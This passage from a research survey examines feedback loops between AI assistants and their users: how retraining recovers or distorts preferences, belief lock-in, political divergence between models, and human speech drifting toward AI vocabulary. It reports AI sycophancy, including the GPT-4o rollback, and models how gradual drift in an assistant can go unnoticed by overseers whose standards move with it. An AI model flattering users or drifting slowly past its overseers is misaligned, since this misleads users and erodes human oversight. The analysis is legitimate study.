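In the first column, the feedback is more than three times as strong as people's response to quality, yet the platform still corrects its mistake. This happens because quality pushes the prediction the same way in every round, while the initial error shrinks a little each time. When b exceeds 1, the error grows each round and the predictions grow without bound. The penalty in the last column prevents this. Hardt concludes that even if clicks depend 90% on how the platform ranks an item and only 10% on its quality, repeated retraining will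 eventually settle on quality.

Retraining recovers the ranking of the videos but not the size of the signal. The good video ends at 0.67 or 0.5, depending on b and d, though its quality is 1. The ranking is enough for deciding what to show first, but it is less useful for deciding whether an assistant is good enough to release.

Even the ranking is sure to be preserved only if the feedback is equally strong for everything. Hardt also gives a formula for the case where it varies. Suppose people's independent liking is 0.2 for candid answers and 0.1 for flattering ones, but they get used to flattery more readily, so the feedback strength b is 0.7 for candour and 0.9 for flattery. With no penalty, candour settles at 0.2/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.67, and flattery at 0.1/(1 − 0.9), or 1. The assistant ends up favouring flattery, although its users' independent preference was two to one for candour.

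### When the human signal moves too

All this depends on a being greater than zero, which means that some part of what people do must be independent of the model. Otherwise, retraining has nothing to recover. The assumption seems reasonable for watch time, since moving a dull video to a different place on the platform doesn't make it less dull. It is less obvious for judgments of tone or deference, where people's standards may come partly from the assistant.

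If the signal and the feedback stay constant, Hardt can measure both from successive predictions alone. For the good video in the first column, the predictions are 0, 0.2 and 0.34. The first step is 0.2 and the second is 0.14, so their ratio gives the feedback, b = 0.7. Subtracting the feedback's contribution from any round's prediction leaves the signal's contribution, 0.2. Applied to an assistant, this method would let overseers compare three successive versions to work out how much of the users' response was their own and how much came from the assistant's influence, without having to find a person it had never influenced.

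Now suppose the feedback is much weaker, at 0.2, while people's independent response grows from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.37. The predictions are

- 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.2
- 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34
- 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.438

A constant signal with feedback of 0.7 gives the same three numbers. In one history the model caused most of the change, and in the other people changed mostly for reasons of their own. Someone who had only the sequence of models could not tell which had happened. Hardt shows that this problem is general. When the signal and the feedback strength both vary over time, which is the case that concerns people worried about co-drift, the feedback can't be determined from the sequence of models alone without knowing more about how the two vary.

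Hardt also proves that the effect of the starting point wears off with retraining under changing conditions, provided the feedback always stays below 1 + d by some margin. But the model then follows changes in the signal, so if people's independent response to candour fades over ten years, a well-regularised assistant will track that decline.

### Loops that go wrong while people stay the same

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tried this kind of loop with small language models and simulated users. Every night for up to a year, the models trained on the attempts from that day that a judge had accepted. In some of the 127 runs, the judge was a separate frozen network that read users' reactions.

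In a shopping task where users knew whether they had got what they wanted, one version of this network misclassified polite thanks from disappointed users as success, and three of its five runs collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to those trained on the true outcomes for two weeks, then slowly declined.

Results were worse on the customer-service task, where the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. The network read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. In Hardt's terms, the reactions contained too little signal about the outcome for retraining to pick up. The network and the customers' way of reacting had both stayed the same, but this fixed standard did not help because the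 customers couldn't see the outcome.

Standard RLHF can also reinforce its own errors. Many developers regularly retrain the reward model on answers from the latest version of the AI, hoping to correct the reward model's mistakes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that this can entrench those mistakes instead. The AI finds answers that the reward model overrates, those answers fill the next set of training data, and the retrained reward model keeps overrating them. The analysis holds people's true preferences fixed. In small simulations, the problem was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent those preferences.

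### Training on the output of earlier models

Models also learn from text and images that earlier models produced. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as a decline in performance as each generation trains on more AI-generated data. The review describes collapse as inevitable if models train on no real data.

Hardt treats new human text as a stable signal. If it makes up a fixed share of each training set and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks every round. With 10% human text, about 35% of the gap remains after ten rounds. The gap shrinks much more slowly if the developer adds each round's data to a growing pool without discarding any. If a tenth of each addition is human text, the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap. These results assume unlimited data and a model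 that fits it perfectly. By contrast, the review warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause a collapse. In either case, human text can keep the model close to an older way of writing only if the people producing it have not picked up the model's habits. Researchers have begun to measure this convergence in speech and writing.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* studies the case where users' tastes drift towards the model's output. If the developer trains only on outputs that users have picked, any kind of output with a large enough head start eventually replaces all the others, and users' tastes settle on it. In an experiment with an image generator, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the simulated users started out preferring cats, cats took over instead. When 90% of the training data came from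 a fixed, balanced set of photographs, the mix of images stayed close to even from both starting points.

The experiment is weaker evidence about co-drift than the theory suggests. Its users preferred aeroplanes from the start, so it mainly shows a model amplifying an existing taste. The proof that enough reference data leads to a single outcome uses very conservative bounds. With users as choosy as those in the experiment, the proof would apply only if their picks made up less than one part in ten billion of the training data. The experiment worked with picks at 10%, which is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

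Models from different companies may also train on one another's output. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) prove that two such models still settle into a stable state if each gets enough real data. But using more human-picked examples to train one model can leave it less aligned with its own users, because the change also affects the other model, whose output carries it back to the first in distorted form.

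### Counting the same evidence twice

People and model can recover from a bad start in Hardt's loop, but not in the one that *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes. The paper defines lock-in as a state in which a belief has become dominant and persistent, and in its mathematical model lock-in is irreversible.

Suppose 100 users and one assistant are estimating an unknown quantity, such as the effect of a drug. In every round, each user makes her own noisy measurement and tells the assistant her current estimate and how confident she is. The assistant combines all the estimates and announces the result, and each user combines it with her own measurements. Everyone reasons correctly, except that each user treats the assistant as an independent source, although its answer already contains what she told it earlier. When her own evidence comes back to her, she counts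 it again, and then reports her increased confidence to the assistant.

Two weights control how far this goes. The assistant counts each user's confidence at a fraction λ₁ of its stated value, and each user counts the assistant's at a fraction λ₂. If N is the number of parties, including the assistant, one unit of confidence held by every user returns to each of them as

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is 1 or less, everyone converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only steadily. Errors in the early measurements then outweigh all later measurements, and the group is certain to converge on a false value. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this. At 0.11, recycled confidence grows by 21% on each trip round the loop.

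This looks alarming for an assistant with a million users, since weights just above 0.001 would be enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues reply that people tend to lower their trust as a group gets larger. How the assistant combines users' views matters more. With the weights above, each of the 100 users counts as a separate witness and adds to the total. If the assistant averaged their views instead, so that together they counted as one witness, λ₁ would be 0.01 and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the assistant's confidence more than their own. Nobody has measured which arrangement is closer to real training on user feedback.

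The theorem also leaves out the users' conversations with one another, their attempts to check facts, and anything the assistant learns from sources other than people. It does not give the size of the error, so a group that started with good measurements could lock in an answer that was only slightly wrong. Questions of taste, such as how blunt an assistant should be, may be harder, though, because users have no new measurements to draw on.

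Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. For each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, they gave 100 copies of the model differing opinions, scored from 0 to 1. Another copy, acting as an authority, read all the opinions and announced a summary. The 100 copies then revised their views based on a set level of trust in the authority. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. However, the copies received no new evidence and were following instructions to consult an authority. Some of the convergence may also reflect how this model summarises disagreements.

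### Looking for lock-in in chat logs

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a separate website over about a year. They extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity is high when two concepts picked at random from users' messages tend to be on distant branches. They focused on concepts about morality, politics and religion.

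If using chatbots narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. If retraining on users' data adds to the narrowing, the trend should bend downwards whenever a new version is released. On the main measure it did at all three version changes with enough data, though some other measures gave weaker or conflicting results for the last GPT-3.5 update. Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for who they were and when they wrote. Version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

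Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The analysis can't show that the new versions had learned narrower ideas from their users. Versions that differed for other reasons might also have changed what people wrote about, and people can mention fewer topics without changing their beliefs. The results match what the loop would produce, but they would also be unsurprising without it.

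### When different users train different models

Lock-in makes everyone wrong in the same way, but AI systems could also diverge because people choose which assistant to use. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

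To see what such audiences might do to a model, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback based on opinion surveys. One model in each pair learned from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican one. They asked both models 160 new survey questions on which the parties disagree strongly. Averaged over five runs, the paired models gave different answers to 12% of the questions for one model family, 21% for another and 41% for the third. In every run, the model with the Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because the study had no pairs trained on the same audience for comparison, but chance wouldn't explain the consistent direction.

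Mixing the feedback largely prevented the split. In a single series of runs with a smaller model, the pair disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, and on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population.

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models that learned from the users who chose them. Small initial differences between the models attracted slightly different audiences, whose feedback enlarged the differences. The models diverged only if users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. The data on real choices are compatible with both outcomes, depending on how large a political difference users perceive between models. Nobody has tested whether people would switch models in response to the differences this training produces. The feedback was also far more one-sided than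 any company is likely to receive.

The simulated users choose models by political fit, and the spiral can occur even if their opinions don't change. The models drift apart because each adapts to a different audience.

### Recovery, shared error or divergence

Hardt predicts that retraining will recover what people independently value. Qiu and colleagues predict that users and their assistant can become confidently wrong together, and Törnberg and colleagues predict that models with different audiences can diverge. These predictions could all be right about different subjects. Hardt's seems the best fit for coding, because programmers can see for themselves whether code runs and the assistant can't easily influence what they find. Models could diverge on political questions, which divide people into groups that may prefer different assistants. Shared error seems most likely in judging qualities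 such as candour and deference, because users have little outside evidence about them and one widely used model may push all users the same way.

Pooling everyone's feedback keeps models from splitting along political lines, but it also puts all the users into a single loop, which makes lock-in easier. In Qiu and colleagues' formula, dividing 100 users evenly between two assistants that learn separately raises the trust weights needed for lock-in from 0.1 to about 0.14, which is only slightly safer. But if both assistants did lock in, they would probably do so on different values, and anyone who consulted both would have a reason to doubt at least one of them.

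## Convergence of human language and culture toward AI text

Many reports suggest that people are picking up AI models' habits of speech and writing, but the reports tend to run together three different claims:

- AI systems write more of the text that people read.
- People who write with AI help produce text that is more alike.
- People speak or think differently even when no AI is present.

A person has changed only if the change persists when the person isn't using the AI. Someone who lets an assistant write her emails may still talk as she did five years ago.

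### Text that AI writes

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave a version of GPT-4.1 the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the ones journalists had written. In 100,000 English sentences, the verb "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Juzek also counted how often the 20 words the model overused most in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, with an average rise of 15.1% across all 34. Words that the model and the journalists had used equally often became 4.5% rarer. Some journalists may have pasted in AI text and others may have picked up its vocabulary, but we can't tell which from the published text alone.

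When AI writes a judgment, its criteria can also replace the person's. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined peer reviews for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI. A detection tool classed 21% of the reviews for 2026 as AI-generated. The researchers chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as human and one classed as AI, and used a language model to list the strengths and weaknesses each review mentioned. AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work and 84% more likely to comment on whether it would scale. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance.

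The AI reviews also had higher scores. The paper's abstract lists the difference as a full point, but the averages in its results are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3.

Both reviews in a pair concern the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain these results, but differences between reviewers might. People who hand their reviewing to an AI may care less about clarity to begin with. The detection tool also makes some mistakes, and the results don't show that any reviewer's own standard has changed. But the conference bases its decisions on the reviews, so the standard it applies to papers can change even if no reviewer's own standard does. An AI developer would face a similar problem if its raters used a chatbot to write their feedback without disclosing it. The next model would then be trained partly on an AI's criteria, recorded as human feedback.

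### Writing with AI help

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, a chatbot to use however they liked. About half of this group had it write much of the essay, while the rest used it lightly or not at all. Among the heavy users, the share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher than among people with no chatbot. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied as everyone else.

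The random assignment doesn't prevent selection bias in this comparison, because participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot. People with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

A second test avoids this problem by using 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after receiving an expert's comments, so the essays record how each student revised without AI. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They converted every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

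The students' own revisions had moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models moved the essays further and mostly in one shared direction, into a region where no student's essay had been. The shift was still large when the models were told only to correct grammar. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed this to the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits, which reversed the student's reason. When asked for general revisions, the models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60%, removing much of the first person.

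The students never saw these edits and might have rejected some of them. Embeddings also need careful handling because a common way of comparing them responds to text length, according to the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026). Length is less likely to explain the grammar edits, and any reader can see the reversed argument.

Ideas can converge as well as phrasing. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-generated ideas made individual stories more creative, according to evaluators, but made different writers' stories more alike. A writer who looks only at her own story sees the improvement but not the similarity, which is noticeable only when many stories are compared.

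*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most studies in this literature compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, which reveals little about what happens when people rework an AI's suggestions. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites a review reporting that language models can narrow or widen a group's range of ideas, depending on how people use them.

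The clearest contrary result comes from programming. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where contestants compete to solve the same data problem. It found no overall narrowing in the approaches contestants took, although variable names and routine steps such as loading data became more alike. Programs also became more alike in the arbitrary starting number that many of them need for random choices. Programmers have long liked to use 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set such a number, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% by May 2026.

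Burtch's explanation is that people make some choices themselves and delegate others. A contestant tells the assistant which method to use but doesn't mention the starting number, so the assistant fills in its default. On this account, ideas would also converge if people let the AI choose the method. This may already be happening slightly, since approaches were slightly more alike in contests with more AI-written code. Unlike most office writing, Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something their rivals missed.

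### Speech when no AI is present

Spontaneous speech is better evidence of change in people, because nobody can paste AI text into a live conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for ChatGPT's vocabulary in podcasts. Their revised study covers 737,083 hours of conversation, up to April 2026. They excluded monologues and filtered out episodes that sounded scripted, using a classifier trained on people's ratings of hesitations and self-corrections.

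They identified ChatGPT's preferred words by having GPT models polish human texts and checking which words became more common. "Delve" came top. They then had to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. Their answer was a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words, which they built in four steps:

1. They left out the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since a speaker who says "delve" more may say those less. They also left out words that GPT models use unusually often or unusually rarely.
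2. From the rest, they picked the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar path over the six years before ChatGPT's release.
3. They gave each word j a weight wⱼ, with no negative weights and a total of 1, so that the weighted average tracked "delve" as closely as possible up to the release.
4. They carried the average forward with the same weights. The expected use of "delve" in month t is Σ wⱼxⱼₜ, where xⱼₜ is the use of word j in that month.

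The estimated effect of ChatGPT is the gap between a word's actual and expected use. To check whether such gaps could arise by chance, Yakura and colleagues also built a control for each of the 100 comparison words. After ChatGPT's release, "delve" diverged from its control more than any comparison word did, relative to how closely each word had matched its control before the release.

The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its control.

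| Type of podcast | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all types | +9% | −35% |

The rise on science and technology shows is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. Sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common on science and technology shows, 13 of them clearly. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common after use of "delve" had fallen. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis using false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT.

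Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found weaker signs of the same change in 22.1 million words from 17 popular science and technology podcasts. Words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no significant change overall. But "realm" and "crucial", also supposedly typical of AI, became significantly rarer. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to Yakura and colleagues' estimate, but it is so rare in speech that the rise could have been chance. "Align" may have risen because podcasters were talking about AI alignment. Anderson and colleagues had no equivalent of the synthetic control, and they acknowledge that many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT.

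Neither podcast study tracks how much AI text each speaker had seen. Some speakers may have learned the words from ChatGPT and others from colleagues who used it. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment to see whether talking to a chatbot is enough for people to pick up its words. In the experiment, 496 people guessed which of six pictures a chatbot was describing, then described the picture aloud. The chatbot consistently used one of two ordinary synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup", chosen at random for each participant.

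After 12 rounds and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. When asked which word they preferred, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

People pick up words from one another to a similar degree, so the effect is not unique to chatbots. The test came only minutes after the game, and participants were describing the pictures for an imagined future player. Some may have kept "mug" because it had worked in the game, without any lasting change in how they talk. The experiment shows that a short conversation can change someone's word choice without their noticing, and the podcasts suggest that such changes can last long enough to show up across a population.

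### How preference training may have produced the vocabulary

Language models use "delve" more often than people do, which imitation of human writing alone would not explain. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, suspected that the excess comes from training on human preferences. They had two versions of a small Llama model, one from before this training and one from after, continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The later version used the verb "underscore" about 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the earlier one. The two versions also differed in other training, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer such words.

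They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. After excluding careless participants, they found that the rest chose the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time. Even this slight preference could matter, because training applies it across a very large number of comparisons. Raters might favour these words because of their own age or dialect of English, or because they are skimming unfamiliar text and take certain words as a sign of quality.

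The evidence for the preference is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, though each person gave up to 20. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between texts, and its figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the true preference could be zero.

A developer can use its own training records to trace a verbal habit more directly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. A reward meant to encourage that personality tended to score answers higher if they mentioned these creatures. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's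 answers as training data. GPT-5.5 had the habit too, although OpenAI never released it with that personality. The case shows that a reward can create a verbal habit nobody asked for, though it doesn't prove that "delve" came from raters.

Such training may affect more than vocabulary. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite evidence that alignment training narrows the range of concepts a model expresses, and that no model tested matches the range of a human population. People who learn from these models would encounter a narrower range of concepts than if they learned from one another.

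### Why "delve" fell

OpenAI's users and staff noticed the word "goblin" because it is odd and easy to count. "Delve" also became notorious, and its use in podcasts began to fall around mid-2024, when many people were discussing it as a sign of AI text.

The models were also changing. When GPT-3.5 polished scientific abstracts, it multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing in them by about 380. GPT-4o multiplied the odds by 40 and GPT-5 by 0.7, which means GPT-5 uses the word slightly less than people do. Speakers may therefore have said "delve" less simply because they encountered it less often.

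That would explain a return to the old level, but not a fall well below it. GPT-5's slight avoidance of "delve" seems too weak a cause, especially as words that earlier GPT models avoided did not become rarer in podcasts. More likely, people began to avoid the word so as not to sound like an AI. Raters may react the same way. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, raters chose the abstract with more of the suspect words only 46.6% of the time when those words included "nuanced", and 54.5% otherwise. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) likewise suggests that raters treat "delve" differently from other words AI overuses.

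This is encouraging, because it suggests that people can reverse a shift that began without their noticing. But they seem to have reversed only the part they could recognise. "Meticulous", which has attracted less attention, is still common. The correction also overshot where speakers had been before ChatGPT. Once people and developers have removed the best-known signs of AI text, whatever else people have absorbed from it may be harder to spot.

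If an assistant gradually taught its users to expect less disagreement, no single word would show it. Users might learn to distrust opening compliments, as they did the word "delve", but still find blunt answers rude.

### From words to values

Anderson and colleagues worry that political and social beliefs could "seep in" as words do. Their data contain only words, however, and there are good reasons to expect values to change less easily. A speaker has no reason to resist saying "mug" instead of "cup", but her views on honesty or loyalty are tied to her other beliefs, her friends and her picture of herself. Switching on X's algorithm changed people's opinions on current issues but not their party allegiance, which is probably closer to a value than word choice is. Burtch's contestants came to write more alike, but they did not solve problems in more similar ways.

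The vocabulary studies support two assumptions behind the worry about co-drift. One is that a single widely used system can push many people in the same direction at once, and the other is that people can change without being able to report it afterwards. Word use can also help trace exposure to AI text, even among people who never use AI themselves, which matters to anyone looking for unaffected judges.

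"Meticulous" is more closely tied to standards than "mug" is, because it is a word of praise. A reviewer who uses it more often might start to look for meticulousness more often, or she might just have a new word for something she always valued. To find out, researchers could ask reviewers who have relied on AI for a year to review papers without it, then compare those reviews with ones they wrote before they started using AI. If the later reviews gave more weight to reproducibility and less to clarity, as the AI reviews at ICLR did, the reviewers' own standards would probably have changed. None of these studies made that comparison.

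## What an overseer whose own standards are moving can still notice

An overseer whose standards are moving can still notice a change in an AI system if the system changes fast enough. A simple model illustrates how fast that is, though its numbers don't come from any measurement.

Suppose the imaginary team's writing assistant becomes more flattering by v units a month on some scale. Each month an overseer compares its answers with her own idea of a normal answer and feels a gap, g. Her idea of normal then moves towards the assistant, closing a fraction k of the gap. The next month's gap is

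gₜ₊₁ = (1 − k) × gₜ + v

The gap stops growing once she gets used to the flattery as fast as the assistant adds it. That happens when k × g equals v, so the gap tends towards v/k.

The table shows the gap that three overseers feel when v = 1. Each raises the alarm if her gap reaches 5.

| Month | Never adapts (k = 0) | Adapts slowly (k = 0.1) | Adapts fast (k = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
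| 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| 24 | 24 | 9.2 | 4.0 |

The overseer who never adapts raises the alarm in month 5, and the slow adapter raises it in month 7. The fast adapter never raises it, because the gap between the assistant's behavior and her standard can't exceed 4 units. After two years the assistant has moved 24 units and her standard has moved 20, so she finds the assistant a little too flattering, about as much as she did after one year.

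If the assistant instead moved 6 units in one month and then stopped, all three would raise the alarm at once, although the total change is much smaller. They would not have long to act on it, because the fast adapter's gap would fall to 4.5 a month later, and the slow adapter's would fall to 4.9 the month after that.

An overseer's chance of noticing drift depends on how fast the AI moves compared with how fast she adapts. The fast adapter notices only drift of more than 1.25 units a month (0.25 × 5), and slower drift can continue undetected indefinitely. She can compare the assistant only with herself, so if both have moved 20 units, it looks to her as if neither has.

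Even the slow adapter may correct too little, because by month 7 her own standard has moved 1.8 units. If she asks the engineers to return the assistant to what now seems normal to her, they will stop 1.8 units short of where it started, and the next round of drift will begin from there.

Real people may not adapt like this. An overseer may never get used to some things, and k probably differs from one quality to another. Nobody knows its value for people who oversee AI. On Chatbot Arena, voters' standards rose roughly as fast as the models improved, and in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, the difference in how engaging people found warm and cold chatbots shrank by more than half. These results make adaptation within months look realistic, but they concern overall quality and enjoyment, so they are a poor guide to how fast people get used to flattery.

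### An experiment on gradual misconduct that did not hold up

An obvious way to test the model is to show people misconduct that either grows gradually or appears all at once, and see which they let pass. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported such a test with results that fit the model well, but Bazerman no longer believes those results.

In the first experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected someone's estimate of its value. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but there was a 10% chance of a check, and they lost $5 if it found that they had approved a bad estimate. Someone who approved an estimate of $14 would therefore roughly break even on average.

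For half the participants, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. For the others, they were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds, and the reported approval rates were 52% after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump. In the group that saw the jump, approval rose from 3% in the first inflated round to 37% in the last, as if participants' alarm had worn off.

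A second experiment suggested that people's perception had shifted too. After 12 rounds, participants guessed the value of the money themselves and earned more if their guess was close. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump.

Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Gino report on the data behind their joint papers. He had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, and the replication did not confirm the original result. Gino had helped collect the data for all four of the paper's studies, and Bazerman had never had the raw data. Gino had faced accusations of unethical behaviour since 2021, and in 2025 she became the first faculty member in Harvard's history to lose tenure, according to GBH's *Harvard professor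 sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025).

The paper's figures should therefore not be treated as evidence here, even though they match the model. The failed replication also doesn't show that people notice gradual change as easily as sudden change. There is good evidence from elsewhere that people's standards can shift with what they see. But this experiment can't support the further claim that people will accept gradual misconduct they would have stopped if it had come all at once.

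### What metrics, testers and the public noticed in April 2025

The evidence on sudden change is better, because OpenAI described in some detail who noticed what when it made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

OpenAI's trial with a small number of users did not reveal GPT-4o's sycophancy. It recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and were researching emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

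The expert testers sensed that the model was slightly off but did not identify the problem. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. One would expect such a vague impression from an overseer who senses a gap but has no way to measure its cause. OpenAI later concluded that the testers had noticed something its metrics missed.

OpenAI finished rolling out the ChatGPT update to all users on a Friday. By Sunday, it could see from usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model's behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

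Oddly, the public objected within days to a model that the trial users had liked. OpenAI doesn't say which signals led it to remove the new behaviour. Perhaps the average results of a small trial hid the strong objections of a few people, which became hard to miss once everyone had the model. Either way, users had little time to get used to the behaviour before OpenAI removed it.

The correction restored only the previous version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and its internal discussions of sycophancy had started before the bad update. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that later in 2025, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o among the improvements in its successor, GPT-5. GPT-4o may have changed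 again in the meantime, but we would also expect this difference if people in April had noticed and reversed only the sudden change, leaving in place whatever had built up before it.

### When users fought the withdrawal

The model also predicts that the fast adapter would object strongly to a sudden correction, even though she never objected to the drift. After two years, her standard has moved 20 units. If the engineers then restored the original assistant overnight, she would feel a gap of 20 units in the other direction, four times the size that alarms her.

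Something like this may have happened when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Within hours, thousands of users were protesting. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days and retired it from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the #keep4o campaign on X. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Wu followed the campaign until March 2026 and used a language model to classify 61,846 posts. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers. Only 2.3% of posts with enough text to classify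 were mainly about alternatives to it.

Some researchers see such attachment as a safety problem in itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) likewise argues that emotional attachment makes people resist updates. Ordinary attachment would be enough to cause this, even if the model didn't want to survive. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment can grow within a month.

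But the protest is ambiguous evidence that people's standards had moved. Many users had built their work around GPT-4o and said that GPT-5 was less creative, and they may have been right. Others objected to how OpenAI made the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and nobody had recorded what these people thought of warm chatbots before they used one.

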